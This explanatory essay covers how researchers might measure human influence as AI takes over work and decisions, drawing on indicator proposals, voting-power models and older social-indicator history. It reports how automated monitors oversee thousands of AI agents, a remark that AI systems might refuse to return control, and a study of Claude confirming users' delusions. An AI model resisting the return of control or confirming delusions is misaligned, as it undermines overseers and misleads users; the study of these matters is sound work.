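| Tax refusal | Governments that need people's taxes | Little force |
| Desertion | Human soldiers and police | Little force |
| Revolt and machine-breaking | Policing that people can overwhelm or win over | Much weaker |
| Votes and lawsuits | Officials and AI systems that carry out the result | Uncertain |

If AI fully replaced human labour, Marx's answer about who should act would change more than his answer about what to do. Legal limits on employers could still help people, but workers could no longer win them by refusing to work. Polanyi's countermovement would lose its unions and have to rely on governments, which would also need people less. Weber's parliamentary inquiries never depended directly on strikes, so the loss of strike power does not undermine them as long as officials and their AI systems answer to parliament.

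The argument also changes what workers should ask for while they still have leverage. A pay rise is worth little to someone about to lose the job, whereas a share in the company could outlast it. Swedish unions sought a similar kind of ownership in the 1970s, when the economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to worker-controlled funds. Employers fought the plan, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election. Unions were therefore trying to turn labour power into ownership before the worry about AI, and the Swedish case shows that even very strong unions can fail to do so.

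*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) looks for a replacement for the strike that would give people economic leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour. One possibility would be to give every citizen control over a small share of the country's computing power, which nobody else could use without that person's consent. A government that controlled the machines could still use them without citizens' consent, so people would need to set up the arrangement while doing that was politically dangerous.

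The case for organising now is strong. But if wages rise before they collapse, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, people will have little reason to strike while their leverage is greatest, and by the time they are angry enough, a strike may no longer work. Jedlička's point about expectations is most useful here, because people who see the loss coming may act before it reaches them. The screenwriters did so in 2023, when AI could not yet do most of their work.

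Organising early has drawbacks. Strikes are expensive, demands for higher pay can speed up automation, and a premature revolt can be crushed, as the Luddites' was. But unions, voting rights and wider ownership would be useful even if AI never replaced most workers, so people don't need to be certain of full substitution to want them. A union that took the argument seriously would accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for shares, seats on the board and a say in what the company automates.

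## New indicators of human influence

A union that wants to bargain while it still has leverage needs a way to tell how much it has left. Nobody can measure human influence over an economy or a state directly, so Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track indicators, measurable quantities that should change as that influence does. They suggest several for each of the three systems in their argument.

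| System | Indicator | Data in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Official figures in most rich countries |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP | No official figure |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | Anthropic's estimate for its own research |
| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | No regular public figure |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Company accounts and household surveys, but no agreed way to sort the industries |
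| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI creates | Occasional estimates |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships with AI | Surveys and analyses of conversations |
| Culture | AI's ability to persuade people and affect their emotions | Experiments, mostly on persuasion |
| State | Complexity of legislation | The laws themselves |
| State | AI's role in law, policy and security | Some public registers, with large gaps |
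| State | Effect of voting and other democratic mechanisms | Academic studies of whether policy follows public opinion |

Labour's share of GDP has one of the best records, but it may fall too late to be useful if wages rise before they collapse. AI's share is harder to define. Suppose a law firm replaces clerks who cost €10 million a year with software that costs €1 million, and charges its clients the same fees. The firm makes €9 million more in profit and the software company makes €1 million in sales. Economists could reasonably put AI's contribution at either €1 million or €10 million, so they would have to agree on a rule before the figure meant much.

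The cultural figures also depend on which content people count. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web, but that people wrote most of the articles in Google's search results. Kulveit and colleagues ask about widely consumed content, so the estimate for search results fits their question better. Both estimates rely on detection software that makes mistakes.

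The length of laws is easy to measure, but laws were getting longer well before AI, and a long statute with clear definitions may be easier to follow than a short, vague one. Information about how governments use AI is less complete. American federal agencies publish lists of their AI systems, but they can leave out national security systems, which include some of the uses that worry Kulveit and colleagues most.

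Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings that trouble in one system is spreading to another, for example through AI's role in lobbying. Lobbying registers typically list clients and payments, so they wouldn't show whether AI wrote the arguments. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, is meant to gather indicators like these in one place. Such a site depends on data that others collect, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep pace.

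### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

For the first figure, Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher,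 and none was at level 5.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work is the closest available thing to a count of company decisions made mostly by AI, but it covers one kind of work at one company. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

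Outsiders can check such figures only as far as the company allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Outsiders may learn more about human influence from Anthropic's oversight figures than from the 26%. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviewed transcripts of their work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 went to people. Business Today reports that one or two in a thousand transcripts were flagged,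 so the agents must have produced 50 to 100 million a week. Only about one in every one or two million reached a person by this route. That may be adequate if the automated monitors are good, but it makes people's control of the agents depend heavily on those monitors.

### Krueger's objection

A researcher who uses AI to go from running one experiment a week to directing ten has handed over a lot of work, but she may well have more influence over her field than before. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many will be pleased.

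Kulveit and colleagues list the same difficulty among their research questions. Measuring how completely people delegate doesn't resolve it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, compared with about half of uses in its chat app. But a business that hands over its invoices may be getting exactly what it wants.

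Krueger suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular way, or asking them directly whether they feel disempowered. He also suggests testing whether they can predict how a system will behave. An artist who can realise a particular vision is more empowered than one who types prompts and picks the best result. But prediction alone is not a sufficient measure, because a woman who knows that the bank's software will refuse her a loan gains little from knowing it.

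Krueger also mentions mathematical definitions of power, which roughly measure how well someone could achieve a wide range of goals from their present position. He illustrates their weakness with a remote control for the universe whose buttons have no labels. Its owner could in principle do anything, but wouldn't know how.

His most practical suggestion is to send human overseers some decisions that they ought to reject, and see whether they do. This would help with a problem in a more obvious measure, how often people override AI recommendations. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking this rate, along with how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

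Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 benefit claims a month. It is wrong about 100 of them, and the officials who check its work overturn 90. A year later they overturn only 9. The software may have improved and now be wrong about only 10 claims, in which case the officials are as careful as ever. Or it may still be wrong about 100, and the officials have stopped reading the claims. The override rate is 0.9% in both cases, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. An auditor could do so by slipping in 20 faulty refusals. Careful officials would catch about 18 of them, and officials who have stopped reading would catch hardly any.

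Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The planted errors have to be rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

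A commenter on Krueger's post raised a different limitation. Officials may notice an error but say nothing for fear of liability, or their office may take far too long to act on a correct report. Planted errors mainly test whether overseers are paying attention, so an auditor would also need to follow each report to see whether anyone changed the decision.

### Counting who can settle a decision

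*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, instead of counting AI use. It examines which groups could settle a decision if their members agreed, and calls each such group a decisive coalition. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

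One proposal would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. It also describes three ways AI can reduce human agency. People can lose their roles in a decision, AI systems can gain roles, or AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide.

For example, a committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because any three members can settle a question and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. If AI systems take two of the seats, one coalition is all human, six have two people and one AI system, and three have one person and both AI systems. People still hold a majority of the seats, but nine of the ten coalitions now include AI.

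The table applies the three measures to several versions of the committee. Where it refers to copies of one model, those copies always vote together, so the table counts only the coalitions that could form.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Seats in each | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | People only |
| Three people, after two seats are abolished | 3 | 2 | People only |
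| Three people and two independent AI systems | 10 | 3 | One has three people, six have two, three have one |
| Three people and two copies of one model | 4 | 3 | One has three people, three have one |
| Two people and three copies of one model | 1 | 3 | AI only |
| Five people who choose from an AI system's shortlist | 10 | 3 | People only |

Influence through a shortlist is hard to measure because counting votes doesn't detect it. If software reduces 40 grant applications to two and five people choose between them, the coalitions are the same as if the people had read all 40. Boudreaux calls this kind of agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options they never see. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop tests for it. An auditor could give the committee some of the rejected applications as well and check whether it would have chosen one.

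In the formal model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee reaches this state when a third copy of the AI model takes a seat, because the copies can then decide everything without the two people. However, a committee of five people that required unanimity would also have only one minimal coalition, made up of all five. Whether the number of coalitions is alarming therefore depends on who is in them.

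The terminal state of one committee is also not necessarily permanent, because a minister could dismiss the AI members. The loss would be irreversible only if the coalition also controlled who sits on the committee and who can change its rules. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might not recover control. The AI systems might not agree to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated.

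Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people if it had to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they lose it permanently. A hospital that delegates all its scheduling to AI but could return to human schedulers within a week would score low on present influence and high on the chance of recovery. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse easily for much the same reason, though he didn't propose a score.

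RAND's model does give legislators a definite proposal to vote on. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The wording would matter a great deal, because requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow two of the five seats to go to copies of one model, while requiring a human majority in every decisive coalition would not.

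### Why copies of one model count for more

Counting seats can understate the power of members who always vote together. The Penrose–Banzhaf index accounts for this by measuring how often each member's vote changes the result. The British scientist Lionel Penrose devised the underlying measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. Banzhaf was interested in places such as Nassau County, New York, whose six supervisors had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three had a majority, so the other three could never change the result.

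A member is critical to a winning coalition if it would lose without that member. If member *i* is critical *c*ᵢ times, the member's share of voting power is

*c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ).

If the five committee members vote independently, each is critical when exactly two of the other four vote in favour, which can happen in six ways. That makes 5 × 6 = 30 such cases across the five members, so each member has 6/30, or 20%, of the voting power. The two AI seats together have 40%, the same as their share of the seats.

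If the two AI seats always vote together, they act as one member with two votes.

| Member | When that member is critical | Count | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pair | One person votes in favour (3 ways), or two people do (3 ways) | 6 | 6/12 = 50% |
| Each of the three people | The AI pair is in favour and the other two people are against, or the reverse | 2 | 2/12 = 16.7% |

The pair has 40% of the seats but half the voting power, and each person's share of that power falls from 20% to 16.7%. The pair needs only one person's support to win, so the people can defeat it only if all three vote against it. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the pair would win seven times out of eight.

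The pair would have the same power if they were two politicians under strict party discipline. But two copies of a model may vote alike without anyone arranging it, and a committee that bought both from the same supplier might not realise it had created a bloc. The same model could also hold seats on thousands of committees. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that decisions millions of people once made separately may in effect pass to a few models.

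The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of real committees. Copies of the same model may also disagree if they have different instructions or information. An auditor could give both AI members the same hundred past cases to see how often they vote together. Any two competent members would agree on easy cases, so cases that divide experts, or on which the model is known to make mistakes, would be a better test.

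### Conversations with Claude

People can also keep all their votes while relying on AI to decide how to cast them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this sort of reliance in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer chat service. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote the disempowerment paper.

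They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A chat transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table combines their results with the frequencies in Anthropic's summary of the study.

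| Distortion | A severe case | Frequency of severe potential | Frequency of signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

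(The last column includes cases with moderate potential, which is why its figure for actions can be higher than the one for severe potential.)

Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and specify how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent such messages came back to say they regretted it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

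The rates are uncertain because severe cases are rare. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard when there are only four levels. A rater that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers also probably undercount actual distortion, since many people who regret taking Claude's advice won't return to say so.

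Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The approval rate was lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them remained satisfied.

This is a difficulty for the 2025 paper's definition of alignment, which relies on whether people get what they want. These users wanted the scripts and the reassurance, so a satisfaction survey would have counted many of the conversations as successes. Regret is a better sign that something went wrong. But people whose wants have fully adapted to the technology, as Winner feared, may never feel regret, and then neither measure would detect the change.

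The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose in the feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether people were relying on Claude in a new way or different people were giving feedback.

The study defines empowerment as understanding one's situation and acting on one's own values, which is much narrower than having influence over institutions. By this definition, an unemployed woman who does both is fully empowered, even if no company or government needs to listen to her. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need it to do either of these things. The study acknowledges that gradual disempowerment is more structural and permanent. It suggests a connection through work, because if teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, any distortion in those teams could spread through the economy and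 culture. That is plausible, but a week of private conversations can't show whether it is happening.

### An index that starts from Weber

AI researchers have also proposed measuring power with concepts taken directly from social theory. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) begins with Weber's definition of power as the chance of imposing one's will within a social relationship despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl made this more precise in 1957 by defining A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do.

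Dahl's definition suggests a way to measure power. Suppose an AI company has a 20% chance of publishing its safety tests if left alone, and a 90% chance if a regulator orders it to. The regulator's power over that action is then 70 percentage points. Kim and colleagues call this the degree of power. With A as the regulator and B as the company, they also record the resources A has, how A uses them, which of B's actions A can affect, what A gives up to make the attempt, and what B gives up by complying or refusing. These last factors matter because a regulator that has to spend years in court to achieve the 70-point increase is weaker than one that can achieve it by sending a letter.

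Dahl's critics thought he had missed less visible kinds of power. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people also exercise power by keeping questions off the agenda. Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that they can shape what others want, so that no conflict arises. Kim and colleagues discuss both criticisms and say that the index could expand to include these kinds of power, but they build it mainly on Dahl. Agenda control in RAND's model closely resembles the power Bachrach and Baratz described, and some of the conversations with Claude are relevant to Lukes's argument.

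The index would compare academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments, two at a time. Kim and colleagues reject a single number for a company's total power, because power over a university may not be comparable with power over a government. They expect the technology sector to be gaining power relative to the other three groups, but they haven't yet measured this. To settle the details, they propose a Delphi process, in which experts from all four groups anonymously answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the answers after each round. Anonymity is particularly useful because some of the experts would be funding others.

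Kim and colleagues define power as a relationship among human actors. If AI systems took over decisions from a city council, the index would have to credit the lost power to other people, such as the company that built the systems. That is correct if the company controls the systems' decisions. If nobody does, the index would miss the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear most. RAND's coalition measures have the opposite weakness, because they count an AI system's seat but don't show who controls the system. Suppose two copies of a company's model hold half the voting power on a committee. If the company can change their votes by editing their instructions, replacing one copy with a competitor's model would break up the bloc. If nobody can reliably direct either model, the replacement may make the AI members disagree more often, but the people on the committee would still have to take back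 a seat to regain direct control of it.

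## Older measures of influence, alienation and technological change

Social scientists were trying to measure both technology's effects on society and ordinary people's influence over government decades before anyone counted the committee seats that AI systems hold. If they already measured most of what AI researchers want to track, monitoring human influence is an old recommendation, and at most some of the indicators are new.

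### The social-indicators movement

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions accumulate faster and faster while laws and other institutions are slow to adjust, a delay he called cultural lag. Critics often accused him of technological determinism. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, finds plenty in Ogburn's writing to support the charge, but also finds that by the 1940s Ogburn described people as relatively free to choose. Ogburn's theory gave him a practical reason to collect data, because people who can see a lag may be able to shorten it.

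In December 1929, President Herbert Hoover appointed a committee to survey social change, and Ogburn directed its research. In 1933 the President's Research Committee on Social Trends published *Recent Social Trends in the United States*, which runs to more than 1,500 pages. Hoover said that, as far as he could learn, nobody had tried before to study all the basic social facts together (statement archived by the American Presidency Project). Ogburn wanted the report to present facts without recommending policies. Cobb and Rixford (1998), in *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, judge that it gave readers little help with the Great Depression, which was then at its worst.

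The next large attempt grew out of a study of the space programme's side effects on American society, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences carried out for NASA in the early 1960s. According to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*, one of the project's books compares the space programme with the railways. The researchers lacked the data to detect most side effects, and in *Social Indicators* (1966), which Raymond Bauer of Harvard edited, some of them called for better data.

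*Social Indicators*, a report for Congress (Knezo, 1973), describes how Albert Biderman took 81 national goals that a presidential commission had set in 1960 and looked for data on each in two standard volumes of government statistics. He found data for only 59% of them. The statistics covered all nine goals for economic growth but only three of the thirteen for the arts, science and technology, and coverage was also poor for democracy and the status of the individual. The gaps are in similar places today, with official figures for labour's share of GDP but none for the effect of voting.

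Senator Walter Mondale wanted a Council of Social Advisers to match the president's Council of Economic Advisers. It would have helped the president report annually on the state of society, and its priorities included alienation and political participation. The Senate passed his bill in 1970 and again in 1972, but the House never acted on it. Bertram Gross and Michael Springer had a longer list of priorities, which included research on how sensitive officials are to public demands. This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues want to know about democratic mechanisms. The 1966 commission on automation also supported a system of social accounts.

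The movement had faded in the United States by the early 1980s. The federal government published three volumes of social indicators, but the Nixon administration kept interpretation out of the first, and later administrations did the same with the other two. In 1975 researchers sent a questionnaire about the first volume to 270 senior federal officials, and no more than 4% of their sample had used it in their work. Over a third had used social indicators from other sources in making policy, so a lack of interest in data doesn't fully explain why so few used the volume.

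Cobb and Rixford list several other causes, including economic worries, a conservative turn against government, and the lack of a common unit, like money, for adding up health and crime. People also disagreed about which changes were improvements. The movement itself was divided. Eleanor Sheldon, who led the Social Science Research Council for most of the 1970s, opposed Mondale's council because she thought researchers needed better data before they advised anyone. She may have been right about the data, but most of the politicians who wanted advice were gone by the time it improved. Still, several European governments established regular social reports, and a large American survey of crime victims survived.

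Knezo foresaw that people might object to officials asking them year after year about their happiness and marriages. That objection is at least as serious now, because Kulveit and colleagues want closer monitoring of how AI systems influence users, which could mean reading people's conversations.

### Asking people whether they have a say

Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller measured influence by asking voters whether they felt they had any. In *The Voter Decides* (1954), a study of the 1952 presidential election, they defined political efficacy as the feeling that one person's political action can have an effect. Interviewers read out statements such as "people like me don't have any say about what the government does", and the researchers combined the answers to four such statements into a score.

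Later researchers split the score in two. Internal efficacy is people's confidence that they can understand politics and take part in it, while external efficacy is their belief that the government would respond if they did. AI could push these in opposite directions. If a chatbot explains a tax bill clearly, a voter's internal efficacy might rise from 3 to 5 on a ten-point scale. If she also learns that software wrote the bill and no legislator read it, her external efficacy might fall from 5 to 3. Her average would still be 4, so a combined score would show no change.

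American surveys have repeated some of these statements for about seventy years. Roughly a third of respondents agreed in 1952 that public officials don't care much what people like them think, compared with about a quarter in 1960 and about two-thirds in 1994. Anyone monitoring AI's effects can use this record as a baseline, but most of the rise in agreement came before modern AI, so it would be hard to blame a further rise on AI without other evidence.

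In 1959 the sociologist Melvin Seeman separated five meanings of alienation, a word that writers had used for almost any kind of modern unhappiness. He defined most of them as expectations, which researchers can measure with surveys.

| Dimension | What it means | A possible example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | Expecting that one's actions won't bring about the results one wants | A claimant thinks no appeal could change the software's decision |
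| Meaninglessness | Expecting not to be able to predict what will follow from one's actions | A borrower can't tell what would get the loan approved |
| Normlessness | Expecting to need disapproved methods to succeed | A student thinks only those who cheat with AI will pass |
| Isolation | Placing little value on goals that society values highly | A man who talks mainly to AI companions stops caring what his neighbours care about |
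| Self-estrangement | Doing things only for some later reward | A novelist edits AI drafts purely for the money |

Seeman took his concept of powerlessness from Marx's account of the worker and from Weber's extension of it to soldiers, scientists and civil servants. Within a century of *Capital*, sociologists had turned part of its critique into something they could measure. David Krueger suggests testing whether people can predict an AI system's behaviour. This is close to what Seeman called meaninglessness, although Seeman would ask people whether they expect to be able to make such predictions.

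Robert Blauner compared alienation across industries in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), using a 1947 survey of about 3,000 factory workers, other researchers' studies and his own interviews at a chemical plant. He found that alienation was low among printers, who still practised a craft, higher in textile mills and highest on car assembly lines. It was lower in automated chemical plants, where workers monitored a continuous process and had more responsibility. According to *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of this research, Blauner concluded that full automation could give workers back control, purpose and a sense of belonging. *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review of the book in Dissent, praised him for not reducing alienation to a vague malaise unconnected to how society is organised.

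The sociologist Duncan Gallie tested that conclusion in 1978 by comparing oil refineries in Britain and France. The technology was similar, but the French workers were much more hostile to management, so automation alone could not explain how workers felt.

A worse problem with using Blauner's method for AI is that it leaves out people who lose their jobs. Suppose a factory's 1,000 workers rate their control over their work at 4 out of 10 on average. The factory automates and keeps 50 technicians, who rate theirs at 9. A survey of employees would show that average control had more than doubled. If the 950 people who lost their jobs count as having no control there, the average has fallen to 0.45. Blauner could reasonably leave such people out when most would find other work, but under full substitution they are the people a survey most needs to include.

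In *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work* (1967), Seeman also tested whether alienation at work spreads to the rest of life. He studied a random sample of working men in a Swedish community and found little support for the idea that alienating work makes people feel powerless or withdraw from politics. This doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who expect problems to spread because people lose money and bargaining power, however they feel. But it means researchers shouldn't use dissatisfaction at work as a substitute for measuring political influence.

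### Judging whether governments respond

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts to rate how countries are governed. Kim and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their index of power over AI. For one question that would have interested Weber, experts rate how likely a legislature would be to investigate a government that had broken the law and to reach an unfavourable conclusion, on a scale from extremely unlikely to nearly certain. The project aims for at least five experts per question in each country.

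Experts may use the scale differently, so V-Dem also asks many of them to rate short descriptions of invented countries. If one expert gives an invented country a 2 where most give it a 3, a statistical model adjusts her other ratings to account for her apparent strictness. The model also gives more weight to experts whose ratings fit the general pattern, and it estimates how uncertain each score is.

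This can correct for one strict expert but not for all the experts becoming gloomier together. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that this might have happened. Expert ratings showed democracy declining around the world, but more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little change. V-Dem's researchers replied that they could find no good evidence of growing pessimism, and that counting election defeats misses subtler ways of undermining a democracy. Experts would have an additional difficulty with AI, because a ministry that lets software draft its decisions may look the same from outside as it did before.

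In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page measured influence on American policy without using expert ratings. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

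On its own, middle-income Americans' support for a policy change predicted fairly well whether the government would adopt it, but it predicted almost nothing once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of changes that one in five rich Americans favoured and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. For middle-income Americans, the adoption rate stayed near 30% regardless of how many were in favour.

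Critics of Gilens and Page pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir had argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens when opinions overlap this much. Gilens and Page maintained that people who get what they want only because the rich also want it are lucky rather than influential.

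Rich and middle-income citizens may agree so often partly because both live in an economy that needs workers. If AI made wages collapse while profits soared, they would probably disagree more, and average citizens would find out whether they had influence or had only wanted the same policies as the rich. A study like this one would reveal this only after a long delay, because its data ended in 2002 and it was published twelve years later.

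### When people come to want what they get

The method also assumes that people's opinions are their own. Suppose a government wants to replace its judges with AI, and 70% of voters oppose the plan. The government's AI assistants spend a year persuading voters until 70% support it, and the government then replaces the judges. A researcher who compared the policy with public opinion when it was adopted would record a success for the average citizen.

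Steven Lukes added this power over people's wants to Dahl's definition, and thought it might be the most effective kind of power. He drew one example from Matthew Crenson's study of two polluted steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls on air pollution in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson thought the company hardly lobbied and that its reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up, so a satisfaction survey in Gary might have found few complaints.

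The main objection to Lukes is that somebody has to decide what people would really want, and a researcher who overrules their own answers may be substituting her preferences for theirs. Lukes suggested watching how people behave when the power over them weakens. Hunt Allcott and other economists later ran roughly this kind of experiment, paying some Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those users' views on policy became less polarised, though they also knew less about the news. A similar experiment with AI advisers could show how far people's opinions depend on the advisers, without assuming which opinions are right.

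### Which indicators are new

| Newer proposal | Closest older measure | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | The same figure in national accounts | Same measure |
| Effect of voting and other democratic mechanisms | V-Dem, Gilens and Page | Same measure |
| Asking people whether they feel disempowered | Efficacy questions | Reusable with questions about AI |
| Testing whether people can predict a system | Seeman's meaninglessness | Reusable, with a test in place of an opinion |
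| AI's role in lobbying | Gilens and Page's data on interest groups | Reusable if lobbyists disclose their use of AI |
| Voting power of AI committee members | Penrose–Banzhaf index | Reusable with AI members added |
| AI's share of major decisions | Studies of who decides in organisations | No full precedent |

AI's share of major decisions is the most likely of these measures to be new, but researchers have already developed most of the methods needed to measure it. In the 1960s Derek Pugh and his colleagues in Birmingham asked 52 organisations about 37 recurring decisions and recorded the lowest rank of employee who could make each one. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, ranging from a person doing everything to the computer deciding what to do and whether to tell anyone. Epoch AI's scale for research tasks is similar but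 has fewer levels. Since well before modern AI, regulators have also had estimates of how much share trading is automated.

Someone could combine these measures now. If AI made 9 of the 37 decisions in a company, its share would be 24%. The scale that Pugh's team used had no place for a decision that no employee makes, because there was hardly any need for one in the 1960s. The new indicator therefore comes from a new premise. It could also change what people do, since a union that learned which nine decisions had gone to AI would know what to bargain over.

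AI's share of decisions would still need interpreting. Mancur Olson, the economist who led the work on the American government's trial social report of 1969, thought a social indicator should measure welfare directly, so that a change in the right direction means people are better off. The encyclopedia article *Social Indicators* explains that figures on health can meet this standard but the number of doctors does not. Krueger's objection applies to AI's share of decisions, which can rise without anyone losing influence that matters, so it is more like the number of doctors.

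The general recommendation to monitor how much influence people have is at least as old as Mondale's bill, and monitoring technology's effects on society goes back to Ogburn. AI researchers have added some new measures.

### What happens when people act on an indicator

Knezo's list of federal grants for social indicators includes work on measurement by the psychologist Donald Campbell. In the 1970s, Campbell warned that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, which is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to schoolchildren's test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to test questions.

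A limit on AI's share of decisions would encourage the same behaviour. Suppose a company makes 100 major decisions a year, AI makes 60 of them, and a new law limits AI's share to 50%. The company could reclassify 30 small decisions that people already make, such as which caterer to hire, as major ones. AI's share would fall to 60 out of 130, or 46%, but it would still make the same 60 decisions.

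An indicator can also fail when nobody cheats. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. In the early 1980s the British government set targets for a broad measure of the money supply, expecting inflation to follow. The money supply grew faster than planned, but inflation fell anyway. AI's share of decisions may likewise track people's loss of influence quite well until a law limits that share. Companies would then have a reason to keep people in the least important decisions, and the share could stay at 50% while people's influence disappeared.

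Using several flawed measures together helps because they rarely fail in the same way. Cobb and Rixford give the example of American crime statistics. Police figures miss crimes that victims don't report, and they can rise because more people have insurance and need a police report to make a claim. The survey of crime victims avoids these problems but depends on people's memories. If both sources show an increase in burglary, then burglary is probably rising.

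Keeping indicators away from decisions would remove the reason to corrupt them, but the three federal volumes were roughly in that position and hardly anyone used them. The consumer price index had more effect because Congress tied Social Security pensions to it. From 1975 pensions rose automatically, whether or not officials took an interest in the figure. But the link also gave people a reason to fight over the index. In 1996 a commission appointed by the Senate Finance Committee concluded that it overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and politicians could see that a lower figure would save the government a lot of money. The government's statisticians did change their methods, but Congress never imposed the commission's figure on them.

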